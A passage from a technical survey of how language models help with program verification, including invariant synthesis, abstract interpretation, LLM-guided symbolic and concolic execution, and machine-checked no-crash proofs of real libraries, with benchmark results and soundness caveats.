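| Data flow | 6.8% | 0.0% |

Data flow means which assignment supplied each value the program used. In the six-line program, the value of s on the right side of line 5 comes from line 2 on the first pass and from line 5 on later passes. For a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, the correct answer had 44 pairs of an assignment and a use. GPT-5.4 listed 260 because it followed the code into other functions that the question excluded.

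One missing pair makes an answer wrong, but this strict scoring doesn't explain most of the failures. Taherkhani and colleagues read all 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and judged only 7% to be near misses or formatting problems.

The 81% for properties that always hold is some evidence that models could help with verification, since a loop invariant is such a property, but the evidence is limited. Some of the questions have yes-or-no answers, for instance whether a date always had eight characters, so a model can sometimes guess correctly, and a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 67%. The properties also only had to hold in the tests that the researchers ran, so they might fail on another input, as might the properties that Daikon guesses from traces.

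*RepoReasoner* (2026) also identifies reasoning across files as a main bottleneck, and finds that models partly relied on memorised code. Engineers have to predict more than execution. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026) lists other things they predict, such as how a build will resolve its dependencies or how a service will respond.

### Programs that do several things at once

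A concurrent program runs several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Suppose two threads each run `s = s + 2` once, starting from s = 0. The result should be 4, but if both threads read s before either writes to it, both write 2 and one update is lost. This is called a data race. The error depends on timing, so it may not appear in a single run. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

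In *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a race detector would report. They generated parallel programs, ran each one under the detector, and had another model write reasoning that led from the code to the result. On a benchmark of about 200 programs, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for predicting whether a program had a race from 64.3% to 72.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 75.2%. A similar model that predicted performance measurements improved from 49.3% to 58.6%.

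These scores are too low to rely on the models' verdicts, since random guessing would be right half the time. The training data is also weak because the detector only reports races that occur during the monitored run, so the models could learn to call a program safe when its race had simply not occurred. Singh and colleagues found the predictions more useful as hints for other models trying to repair races. Hints from a trained 14-billion-parameter model raised those models' success rates by 6.1% to 11.1% compared with relying on their own feedback.

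Two other systems rely less on the model's predictions. In *CIR+CVN* (2026), a language model writes a simplified description of how the threads coordinate, and a verifier explores every interleaving the description allows. The model no longer has to predict the interleavings, but if its description leaves out a lock or a thread, the verifier checks the wrong program. In *Mizzle* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tries to prove in a formal logic that a race exists, and a valid proof establishes that it does.

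### What an error costs a verifier

Many of these errors do little harm if the model only proposes invariants. A model that gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 wrong can still suggest "s = 2i", and the checker will do the arithmetic. String errors on a particular input matter little if the verifier can run the code on that input. Repeated errors are a bigger problem, and GPT-5.2's clustered errors on CRUXEval suggest they could be common with some functions. Declaring a broken program runnable is also harmful if the model chooses which programs get checked.

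If a model's prediction alone decides whether code passes, a high test score can be misleading when faults are rare. Meta's termination test had equal numbers of programs that stop and programs that can run forever. *CWM* notes that real software typically has hundreds or thousands of loops that stop for each one that doesn't. Suppose one loop in 1,000 can run forever and a model judges both kinds with 94% accuracy. Among 100,000 loops, it would catch 94 of the 100 bad ones, miss the other six, and raise 5,994 false alarms.

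A sound checker would never approve those six, because it requires a reason that each loop stops, such as the falling value of n − i in the six-line program.

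## Experiments with abstract interpretation and loop invariants

Abstract interpretation can find some loop invariants without a language model. The six-line program is small enough to work through by hand.

### The six-line program on intervals

The analysis keeps one interval for each variable at line 3, where the loop tests its condition. The input n can be any whole number from 0 upwards, so its interval is [0, ∞).

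| Step | i at line 3 | s at line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after lines 1 and 2 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| After one pass through the loop | [1, 1] | [2, 2] |
| Join of the two rows above | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Widening | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| Another pass, joined with the start | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |

The *join* of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains both. The analysis needs a join at line 3 because a run can get there from line 2 or from the end of a pass. More passes and joins would give [0, 2] and [0, 4], then [0, 3] and [0, 6], and so on forever, because n has no upper limit. *Widening* ends this by replacing any bound that is still growing with infinity. The next pass changes nothing, so the analysis has reached a *fixed point*, and its intervals cover every pass of every run.

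The result proves that s is never negative but not that s = 2n, because the first join lost the relation between s and i. Before the join, the analysis had i = 0 with s = 0, and i = 1 with s = 2. Afterwards it could no longer rule out i = 0 with s = 2. Fixing n at 3 wouldn't help. Without widening, the interval for i would settle at [0, 3], but the upper bound of s would still rise by 2 on every pass.

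Richer sets can close this gap. Octagons, which bound the sum or difference of two variables, can record i ≤ n but not s = 2i. Polyhedra can record any linear inequality, so an analysis using them would find both without a model, but it would need more computation. A model's guess is therefore most useful when the invariant would take too much computation to find or has a form the analysis can't express, such as a product of variables. Once someone supplies "s = 2i and i ≤ n", the three checks described earlier complete the proof.

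### Language models as abstract interpreters

A model could also carry out the whole interval analysis itself, in text. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, tested this on 22 C programs from a 2019 verification competition. They translated the programs into a small language with whole-number variables, input, assignments, `if` and `while`. They labelled each point in the code and marked where to join intervals and where to *filter* them (keep only the values that satisfy a condition). The model had to give an interval for every variable at every point. UAutomizer, a conventional verifier, then checked whether the intervals covered all the values that could occur.

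The researchers tried two prompting strategies. In the *compositional* strategy, the model works through the program statement by statement, passing each result to the next and repeating a loop's body until nothing changes. In the *fixed point equation* strategy, the model writes an equation for each point in the program. For the start of line 4 in the six-line program, this equation would join the intervals from line 2 with those from line 5, then filter the result by i < n. The model then solves the equations using a worklist, a list of points whose intervals may still change. Whenever a point's intervals change, the model adds the points that depend on it to the list, and it stops when the list is empty.

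| Model | Compositional | Fixed point equations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 10 | 5 |

(Programs, out of 22, for which the intervals were sound at every point. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, managed at most seven with either strategy.)

Gemini wrote every equation correctly for all 22 programs, so its failures with the second strategy came from solving the equations. Models often continued after they had finished, putting settled points back on the worklist. They also failed to widen after long iterations, and DeepSeek-R1 mixed up the order of operations in a program with six nested loops. Sometimes a model jumped to intervals that the correct steps would never have produced. Mitchell and colleagues call this short-circuiting. They don't single out joins as a source of errors.

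Some mistakes left the result sound. Gemini once filtered [0, 0] by the condition i ≤ 9 and wrote [0, 9], which is too wide but still contains the true value. The scores don't penalise such mistakes. A model could even have earned full marks by answering (−∞, ∞) for every variable, which is sound but useless.

The researchers also gave four of the programs to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Both got every interval right on three. On the fourth, which has six nested loops, DeepSeek-R1 was right at 31 of 33 points when it used equations but at only 8 when it used the compositional strategy, and o1 never got more than 10 right. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so current ones would probably do better. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters*, the revised version of the paper, emphasizes the errors more.

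A single unsound step can make the final result false even if every later step is correct. Suppose a model analyses the six-line program but stops after the first join and outputs [0, 2] as the range of s. This would imply that the program returns at most 2. If other code used the returned value to pick an item from a list of five, that code would pass the analysis but fail when n = 3.

An ordinary program can run the first two of the three invariant checks on a model's intervals. For example, the claim that s lies in [0, 2] fails the second check because one more pass can raise s to 4. A verifier could therefore accept useful intervals even if the model reached them by short-circuiting.

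Mitchell and colleagues don't know whether the written steps correspond to anything inside the models. They suggest looking for internal mechanisms that handle particular parts of the analysis, such as widening. Jin and Rinard's probes recovered a simple abstract interpretation from hidden states, but their programs had no loops, so the analysis didn't need widening.

### Having the model write the analyser

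A model could write an analyser's rules instead of analysing each program itself. An interval analyser needs a rule for each operation, such as [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] for addition. If a tool proves a rule sound for all intervals, the analyser can use it on any number of programs without running the model again.

Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, built a system that uses a language model to synthesize abstract interpreters for verifying neural networks. Such verifiers prove, for example, that every input within a given range produces an acceptable output. The researchers chose neural network verification partly because the sets involved are bounded, which makes the task easier for a language model. Ordinary programs often need unbounded sets, so the results may not carry over to them.

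One of their examples is HardSigmoid, a function that equals x/6 + 1/2 for x between −3 and 3, 0 below that range and 1 above it. A naive interval rule calculates x/6 + 1/2 at both ends of the input interval. This works for intervals between −3 and 3, but it gives [1.5, 2] for [6, 9], where the function is always 1. The actual task was harder, because the analysis also keeps linear bounds on each value, and nobody had published a rule of this kind for HardSigmoid that was sound for all inputs.

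The model proposes several candidate rules in a special-purpose language. Software checks their syntax, and a second model repairs any mistakes. A solver-based tool then either proves a rule sound for every possible input or returns a counterexample. The system also scores each unsound rule by how far it is from being sound. The next prompt includes the best candidate so far and its counterexamples. Gu and colleagues report that the resulting rules matched handwritten ones for common operations, and that the system found precise, sound rules for complex operations that had none in the literature.

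In this system, a bad proposal from the language model only wastes time, because the trusted base includes the proof tool and the compiler that turns rules into working code, but not the model.

*ABSINT-AI* (2025) instead describes an analyser based on abstract interpretation that uses a language model to take account of variable and field names. These names often indicate what a value is for, but conventional analysers ignore them. However, names can also mislead models, as the renaming experiments showed, and a model's output is extremely difficult to guarantee, according to the paper.

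### Finding the mistake in a model's reasoning

In most experiments that combine models with verifiers, the model proposes an invariant and conventional tools handle the proof. The systems described below use only the text a model writes, not its hidden states. Their results are evidence that models can write useful invariants, but not that a probe could extract one.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LORIS. When an invariant fails, LORIS prompts the model to explain why the invariant should work, then looks for the faulty step in the explanation. The paper's example is a loop that starts with a = 0 and j = 1 and continues while j ≤ m, where m is positive. Each pass adds 1 to j and either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The goal is to prove that a ends up between −m and m.

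GPT-4o proposed that −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0. These statements are all true and every pass preserves them, but they aren't enough. When the loop ends, the verifier can infer that j > m but has no upper bound on j, which could be m + 100. The missing statement is j ≤ m + 1, which plays the same role as "i ≤ n" in the six-line program.

When told only that its invariant was too weak, the model made it worse by replacing the bounds on a with "a lies between −m and m", which a loop iteration starting at a = m can break. LORIS instead asked the model for a step-by-step proof, in which it wrote that j = m + 1 when the loop ends. A separate session of the model translated this step into the formula "if j > m, then j = m + 1", which the solver Z3 found invalid. LORIS reported the faulty step to the model, which then added j ≤ m + 1 to the invariant.

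The translation into formulas can go wrong. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 18 errors. Such errors can produce misleading feedback, but they can't make LORIS accept a bad invariant, because Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, makes the final check.

The experiments compared LORIS with two earlier systems on 460 C programs, each with a single loop. LaM4Inv gives the model counterexamples and combines the parts of its guesses that pass checking. Clause2Inv prompts the model for short clauses and combines them. All three systems used GPT-4.1 and had the same time and token limits.

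| | LORIS | LaM4Inv | Clause2Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one of five runs, out of 460 | 445 | 414 | 409 |
| Share of all runs that succeeded | 93.1% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| Average time per success | 55.9 s | 40.5 s | 12.4 s |
| Solved on a separate non-linear set, out of 50 | 45 | 25 | 42 |

For 140 of the 445 programs, the model's first guess failed in all five runs and only a later guess succeeded. Some of these successes may be due only to the extra attempts. The comparison with LaM4Inv is fairer, because it also tries repeatedly but gives a different kind of feedback. The benefit also depended on the model. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, LORIS solved more programs than Clause2Inv (431 against 408), but a slightly smaller share of its runs succeeded (81.9% against 82.6%).

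LORIS does worse when the model misunderstands the program as a whole. In one program it failed to solve, a branch changes the sign of y when y > 10w and z ≥ 100x. Throughout the loop, z = 10w and y ≤ 100x. The branch can never run, because its conditions would require y > z ≥ 100x, which contradicts y ≤ 100x. GPT-4.1 missed this and tried to find an invariant that allowed y to be negative. Correcting individual steps didn't lead it to reconsider whether the branch could run.

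### How much a model adds to a good verifier

In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model was needed. Their system, VerIbmc, combines open models with a verifier called ESBMC. It first runs ESBMC alone, then tries simple comparisons such as x ≥ 1 as invariants, and asks a model only if both fail. Across all the models and settings they tried, the 499 problems divided as follows:

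| What solved the problem | Problems |
|---|---|
| ESBMC alone | 114 |
| Simple comparisons | 75 |
| A model's guess | 248 |
| Nothing | 62 |

So 43% of the solved problems didn't need a model. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, brought the total to 431.

VerIbmc can also use guesses that are partly wrong. In one program, x starts at 1 and y at an unknown value. While x ≤ 10, each pass sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y is below 10 after the loop. A model might propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC rejects y = 0 because y can start at any value, but it confirms the second part. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0 and therefore below 10.

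VerIbmc's advantage over conventional tools depended heavily on the programs. CPAchecker was the best of the conventional verifiers in the comparison.

| Programs | VerIbmc | CPAchecker |
|---|---|---|
| 366 from four established sets | 346 | 206 |
| 43 simple competition programs | 36 | 19 |
| The other 111 competition programs | 49 | 57 |

The first two groups consist mainly of programs with one loop and whole-number variables. The last group includes nested loops, arrays and pointers, and CPAchecker was ahead on it. The models still helped on harder programs, since VerIbmc solved 85 of the 154 competition programs and ESBMC alone solved only 43. But that gain came partly from starting with a weaker verifier.

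The choice of programs also affects how the model-based systems rank. Clause2Inv leads LORIS by 356 to 351 in the published results on the four established sets. Three of those sets first appeared with Clause2Inv or LaM4Inv. All of them are public, so the models may have seen the programs and their invariants in training. 14 of VerIbmc's 431 proofs hold only if whole numbers can grow without limit, so they don't cover the kind of overflow that breaks the 32-bit version of the six-line program.

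Wei and colleagues used a stronger starting point, UAutomizer, and longer programs. Their 866 test problems average 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in the sets used for most earlier systems. GPT-5.2 produced a correct invariant for 710 of them. The table shows how many problems each system solved using GPT-5.2 that UAutomizer alone couldn't solve in the same time.

| System | 60-second limit | 500-second limit |
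|---|---|---|
| Quokka, one guess | 21 | 1 |
| Quokka, best of eight guesses | 25 | 3 |
| Lemur | 13 | 2 |
| Clause2Inv | 13 | 1 |

Given 500 seconds, UAutomizer solved nearly all the problems that the guesses helped with, so the guesses mainly saved time on these problems. Even the speed comparison somewhat favours Quokka, because it checks eight guesses by running sixteen verifier queries at once. The guesses made more difference on a set of problems that earlier researchers had picked for their difficulty. UAutomizer solved none of them in ten minutes, while Quokka solved 24 and Lemur 20.

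Wei and colleagues examined 50 verifier timeouts to find out why correct invariants so often failed to help.

| What the model had proposed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The property to be proved, or something very close to it | 23 |
| A trivial fact, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| A false invariant | 7 |
| A correct invariant, but the property itself was false | 6 |
| A strong invariant that still wasn't enough in the time allowed | 5 |

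In nearly half the cases, the model's guess repeated the property the verifier had to prove. False guesses were a small part of the problem.

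## Experiments with symbolic execution

Interval analysis finishes on the six-line program but loses the relation between s and i. Symbolic execution keeps that relation exactly and never finishes.

N stands for the unknown input. Each time the engine reaches line 3, the run splits into one path that leaves the loop and one that continues. The conditions recorded along a path make up its *path condition*.

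| Passes through the loop | Path condition | Which means | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not 0 < N | N = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 < N, not 1 < N | N = 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 < N, 1 < N, not 2 < N | N = 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 < N, 1 < N, 2 < N, not 3 < N | N = 3 | 6 |

On each path, the solver finds no N that satisfies the path condition and makes the function return anything other than 2N. After a thousand paths, the engine has covered the inputs from 0 to 999, which ordinary testing would have done faster. Symbolic execution is even less useful on the 32-bit version, because the fault first appears on a path with more than a billion passes through the loop.

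Symbolic execution does much better when one path covers many inputs. For example, a function that returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise has two paths that together cover every input.

Besides loops, a series of checks can cause this *path explosion*. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of code that checks one input character after another, as file parsers do. Each check doubles the number of paths, so three checks give eight paths and thirty give over a billion. The survey describes two other main obstacles. Some conditions are too hard for the solver, especially those with non-linear or floating-point arithmetic. Programs also call things outside themselves, such as files, networks and devices, and somebody has to model how these behave before the engine can follow the call.

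### A language model in place of the solver

*Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, by Li and colleagues, introduces AutoExe, a tool that replaces the solver with a language model. It works in four steps.

1. It groups the program's paths by which lines they run. Runs that differ only in the number of passes through a loop run the same lines, so the number of groups is finite.
2. For each group, it deletes the lines that no path in the group reaches, and then the lines that can't affect the property being checked. What is left, the *slice*, is still ordinary code.
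3. It shows the model the slice, with what to assume at the start and the property to check, and asks whether the property always holds.
4. It starts with the smallest slice and stops at the first "no". If it never gets one, it declares that the property holds.

The six-line program has two groups of execution paths. The slice for the group that skips the loop is trivial. For the group that enters it, the slice is the whole program, because every line affects the result. AutoExe therefore finishes where a conventional engine doesn't, but only by giving the model the original problem to solve.

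Slicing helps more when a program has many branches. In one of the paper's examples, a function rounds a number to the nearest integer, and the false claim to be checked is that rounding never increases the absolute value. GPT-4o mini accepted the claim when given the whole function (430 tokens), but correctly rejected it when given a 69-token slice containing only the branch for positive numbers ending in ".5".

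Li and colleagues tested seven open models on both whole programs and slices. On 85 Python programs whose properties came from the problem descriptions, slicing raised average accuracy from 86.4% to 91.1%. On 31 C and Python programs with handwritten properties, it raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 72.4%. Small models tended to gain most, and one of the larger models, Gemma3-27B, did worse with slices on both sets. The 85 programs were solutions to published exercises, so most were presumably correct, and a model that always answered "yes" might have scored well on them.

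The researchers also tested models on five known crashes in the X11 client software, which has about 244,000 lines of C. Two small models each recognised three of the crashes when given slices, one when given the relevant functions, and none when given whole files. Each slice was the smallest one that exposed the bug, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the models would have raised on the other slices.

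Li and colleagues prove that a property of a slice carries over to every path in its group, so the splitting is sound in theory. Even then, the final verdict is only as reliable as the model's answers. AutoExe's splitting is also approximate, because it uses a lightweight parser and matches functions by name. The researchers accept this because the model is approximate anyway. If the model answers "no", somebody can look for a failing input in a small piece of code, but a "yes" can't be checked without doing the proof some other way.

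### Imitating KLEE

A more ambitious idea is to have the model produce a symbolic engine's entire output. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80 short C programs and the files KLEE generated for them, then tested it on 20 new programs of 7 to 25 lines.

KLEE writes one set of files for each path it explores, so the number of sets equals the number of paths. The model predicted this number correctly for 4 of the 20 programs, and it did best when there were few paths. For a 15-line program with 1,002 paths, it predicted 12. The model also had to produce the path with the most conditions. The researchers counted 4 of its 20 answers as correct, but in two of those four, the model's path had a different number of conditions from KLEE's.

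This result comes from an older model and a very small sample. With 4 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. Feng and colleagues also compared only the number of files, not their contents, so the 20% success rate doesn't show that a fifth of the output was usable.

### Three divisions of labour

More recent systems keep the symbolic execution engine and give the model a narrower task. Whether such a system is still sound depends on the task and on whether it reports a bug or claims there is none.

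| What the model does | A reported bug | A claim that no input fails |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the next path | As reliable as the engine | Sound if the engine finishes every path |
| Models missing or difficult code | Real if the original program fails on the same input | Sound only if the substitute allows everything the real code can do |
| Decides the path condition | Real if the original program fails on the same input | Not sound, since one wrong "impossible" can hide a path |

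Running the original program can confirm a reported bug, but verification needs the last column.

### Picking the path

This is the safest of the three jobs. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes it as a remedy for path explosion. There is little evidence that models do it well. In *Agentic Concolic Execution*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model choose which earlier input to explore from next, and a preliminary comparison showed no significant difference from conventional strategies such as depth-first search, which always continues from the newest path.

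The order in which paths are explored can matter a great deal. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolon*, ran KLEE with 16 different search strategies on 32 real programs, and the best strategy covered 7.4 times as many lines as the worst. A model that guided the search well could therefore help, but Luo and colleagues' model doesn't seem to have done so.

### Deciding the condition, then running the program

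The model does much more in the rest of Luo and colleagues' system, ConcoLLMic. ConcoLLMic uses *concolic execution*, which starts from an actual run. Running the six-line program with n = 3 gives the last path condition in the table above. Reversing its final part, "not 3 < N", gives a condition that n = 4 satisfies, so the next run uses n = 4.

In ConcoLLMic, one model agent chooses a branch to reverse and describes the new condition, in English if that is easiest. A second agent looks for an input that meets it, using Python and the solver Z3. One test program takes two numbers and fails if at most 20 representable floating-point numbers lie between them. The starting inputs, 1.00 and 1.00001, have 84 between them. A conventional engine would pass the solver hundreds of conditions about individual bits. The second agent instead wrote a short script that counted upwards from 1.0 and found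 that 1.000002384185791 met the condition as the second number.

ConcoLLMic then runs the program on the new input to check whether it reaches the intended lines. On eight C and C++ programs, it covered between 115% and 233% more branches on average than four conventional symbolic tools. It found 11 previously unknown bugs across these and four mixed-language programs, and developers have confirmed or fixed nine. No conventional tool found more than five of the 11.

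These are good results for testing. But when the second agent wrongly concludes that no input satisfies a condition, there is no input to run, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

*NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. It uses Z3 to work out the conditions for reaching a given line, and the model writes a test that meets them.

### Helping the solver with difficult code

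In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) still rely on the solver but have the model write helper code for the parts the solver can't handle. Their system, Gordian, is built on KLEE. One of their example programs sets b to the remainder when a² + 6 is divided by 97 and, if b is 42, asserts that a is above 20.

Gordian first replaces the calculation with a new unknown, so the solver only has to handle "b = 42" and the condition on a. The model also writes a function that runs the calculation backwards. For b = 42, this function returns 91, which satisfies the assertion, and 6, which breaks it. Gordian runs the original program on any input it finds this way, so a mistake in that function can't produce a false report.

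Bouras and Mechtaev compared Gordian with ConcoLLMic, using the same three language models for both. They tested the tools on 53 "logic bombs", short programs that each hide a target behind one kind of obstacle.

| System | Targets reached, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Gordian | 45 to 50 |
| ConcoLLMic | 33 to 35 |
| KLEE, three versions | 21 at most |

Gordian also used about 7% to 15% as many tokens as ConcoLLMic. This is the most direct evidence that helping the solver is better than replacing it, but the programs average about 20 lines and come from a benchmark designed to defeat symbolic engines.

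Bouras and Mechtaev explain that if Gordian reports that a path's conditions have no solution, this means only that it found none with its approximations in the time allowed.

Symbolon goes further and lets the model change what the program does. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the program reads a TIFF image file, and a 16-bit number in the file sets how many times a loop runs. That number can be as high as 65,535, but the 300-byte test files have room for at most 23 entries, so the model rewrites the loop to run a fixed number of times based on this limit. It also removes a print statement and replaces a difficult multiplication with a constant. KLEE then explores the rewritten program, and Symbolon replays the resulting inputs on the original.

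Rewriting the code increased line coverage 3.69-fold on average across the 32 programs over 12 hours, including rewriting time. By making the code easier to explore, it also narrowed the gap between the best and worst search strategies from 7.4-fold to 1.7-fold. Zhu and colleagues applied Symbolon to the Linux kernel and found 21 previously unknown bugs.

The rewritten program cannot be used to prove that the original is safe. If a model capped the loop in the six-line program at 23 passes, KLEE could finish analyzing the capped program and find no error, even though the 32-bit version would still overflow.

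### Standing in for a database

In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) tackle missing code on a much larger scale, studying 11 open-source web applications with a total of 1.16 million lines of Python. Most of the code depends on a database, which the symbolic engine CrossHair can't follow.

An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 reads each application and writes a substitute for its database. For example, when the program looks up an order, the substitute returns an order with unknown contents, restricted only by rules the agent found in the code, such as a maximum length. The agent also writes a contract for each function. On its own, CrossHair could execute 4.5% of the 5,406 functions with contracts. Properly starting the web framework raised this to 29.5%, and the agent's substitutes raised it to 81%.

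CrossHair reported violations in 2,113 functions, but a separate agent judged that only 241 of these were due to real bugs. The false alarms often occurred because the substitute had returned something that the real database never could. To confirm the remaining reports, the system wrote tests and ran them on the unmodified applications.

It reproduced 1,050 bugs in all, but CrossHair had found only 221 of them. The agent had noticed the other 829 while writing contracts. The researchers also had the same model just read the code, which led to 1,824 reproduced bugs at a lower cost. However, reading missed 312 of the 1,050, and 45 bugs were found only by CrossHair. In one of these, a password of more than 100 characters caused a server error in the chat application Zulip. A reader can easily overlook an unusual input like that, while a solver doesn't favor common inputs over unusual ones.

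A reproduced failure isn't always a fault that developers would care about. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 failures without knowing which method had found them, and judged 72% to be real bugs.

The experiment achieved much less as verification. CrossHair explored every path in only 3.6% of the functions, and Granberry and colleagues describe even that as strong evidence rather than proof. If the agent adds a rule that the real database doesn't enforce, CrossHair never tests records that break the rule. A contract that is too weak is just as hard to notice, because it never triggers a warning.

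## Machine-checked proofs of real software and what they leave open

A formal proof also covers the paths that CrossHair could not explore. In 2026, language models began writing such proofs for software in everyday use, and people began looking for gaps in what the proofs cover.

### How a model and a proof checker work together

A person or a model first states the theorem in the checker's language, and the model then writes a proof. Each time the checker rejects a proof, it returns an error at the point where the proof fails, and the model uses the error to revise the proof.

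The error messages matter a good deal, as the six-line program can illustrate. Lean programmers often write a loop as a function that calls itself:

```
def go : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     s => s
  | k + 1, s => go k (s + 2)

theorem doubles (n : Nat) : go n 0 = 2 * n
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up. The function `go` takes the number of passes left and the current value of s. If no passes are left, it returns s. Otherwise it adds 2 to s and continues with one fewer pass. The theorem is that `go` returns 2n when it starts with n passes left and s = 0.

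A natural first attempt is induction, which means proving the theorem for n = 0 and then proving that if it is true for some n, it is also true for n + 1. The case n = 0 is easy. For n + 1, the first pass turns `go (n + 1) 0` into `go n 2`, so the model has to show that `go n 2` equals 2(n + 1). But it may assume only that `go n 0` equals 2n, which is no help with a run that starts from 2. The checker rejects the attempt and displays the assumption next to the equation that still needs a proof. Comparing the two suggests the repair, which is to prove something stronger about every starting value:

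go n s = s + 2n

Now the induction works, because go (n + 1) s = go n (s + 2) = (s + 2) + 2n = s + 2(n + 1). Setting s to 0 gives the original theorem. The stronger equation serves as a loop invariant, and the model can find it without tracing any execution.

Some verification tools require the model to write less of the proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, the author supplies contracts and invariants and a solver looks for the remaining steps. Lean usually needs the steps in more detail. The 2025 vericoding benchmark gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. Models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, and the difference in how much proof they had to write probably explains some of the spread. Because the specifications were given, a model couldn't make its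 task easier by choosing a weak one.

Those rates belong to models that are now more than a year old. By the autumn of 2026, the targets were whole compiled programs.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing them. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that pass whatever bytes they receive to the code under test. A simplified entry point looks like this:

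```
fuzz_test(data, size):
    document = parse(data, size)
    free(document)
```

Nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, because the test fails only if the program crashes, misuses memory or violates an assertion (a condition the developers wrote into the code).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project with the formal-methods company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. The fuzz test already contains most of a specification. To get a theorem from it, one replaces the inputs that the fuzzer happened to try with all inputs up to some size:

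for every input d smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when it runs on d.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the absence of these failures for 239 entry points across 123 libraries in a few weeks. No fuzzer could try every input the proofs cover, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

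The theorems are about machine instructions, not source code. The researchers compiled each program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Rocq's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, accepted them.

The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the proofs' total length. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proof had a similar ratio, about 23 lines per line of C, but seL4's developers proved that their kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is far more than proving that it doesn't crash.

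Trying to prove a false theorem is also a good way to find bugs. Suppose a loop writes to position i of a 40-byte buffer, with positions numbered from 0. The proof must show that i is below 40 at every write. If nothing in the code limits i, the model gets stuck at that step and can then look for an input that makes i reach 40. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, as well as logic errors.

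Where Claude had to fix the code first, the theorem holds only for the fixed version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points are therefore the successes from a longer list. A library with a proved entry point may also have functions that the entry point never calls and that its proof does not cover.

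The modelled machine is also simpler than most real ones. It runs one thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and loads programs that already contain all their library code (*static linking*). Most programs instead load shared libraries when they start (*dynamic linking*). OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and hardware faults among the risks the proofs do not cover. The theorem does not protect against data races, because they could not occur on the modelled machine.

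### The same approach on ordinary PCs

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most servers and PCs use x86 processors, and most Linux programs rely on the C library glibc, whereas Anthropic and Theorem used a smaller one called musl. They acknowledge this mismatch, which is the starting point for *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 began their project in mid-September 2026 and had a first proof by the end of October.

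Leip's comparison of `strcmp`, a small function that compares two pieces of text, shows why proofs are harder on x86. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, with 4 jumps and one exit. The version that glibc chose for the project's x86 processor has 316 instructions, 45 jumps and 12 exits, because it is hand-optimised for speed. A proof can't skip this function, since glibc calls it while starting up. Before it reaches its own code, even a very simple C program on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as it would with musl on RISC-V.

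The published Lean proof covers every run of a Linux program, from the moment the operating system starts it to the moment it exits. It assumes that the processor matches the one in the researchers' test machine, that the kernel does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it.

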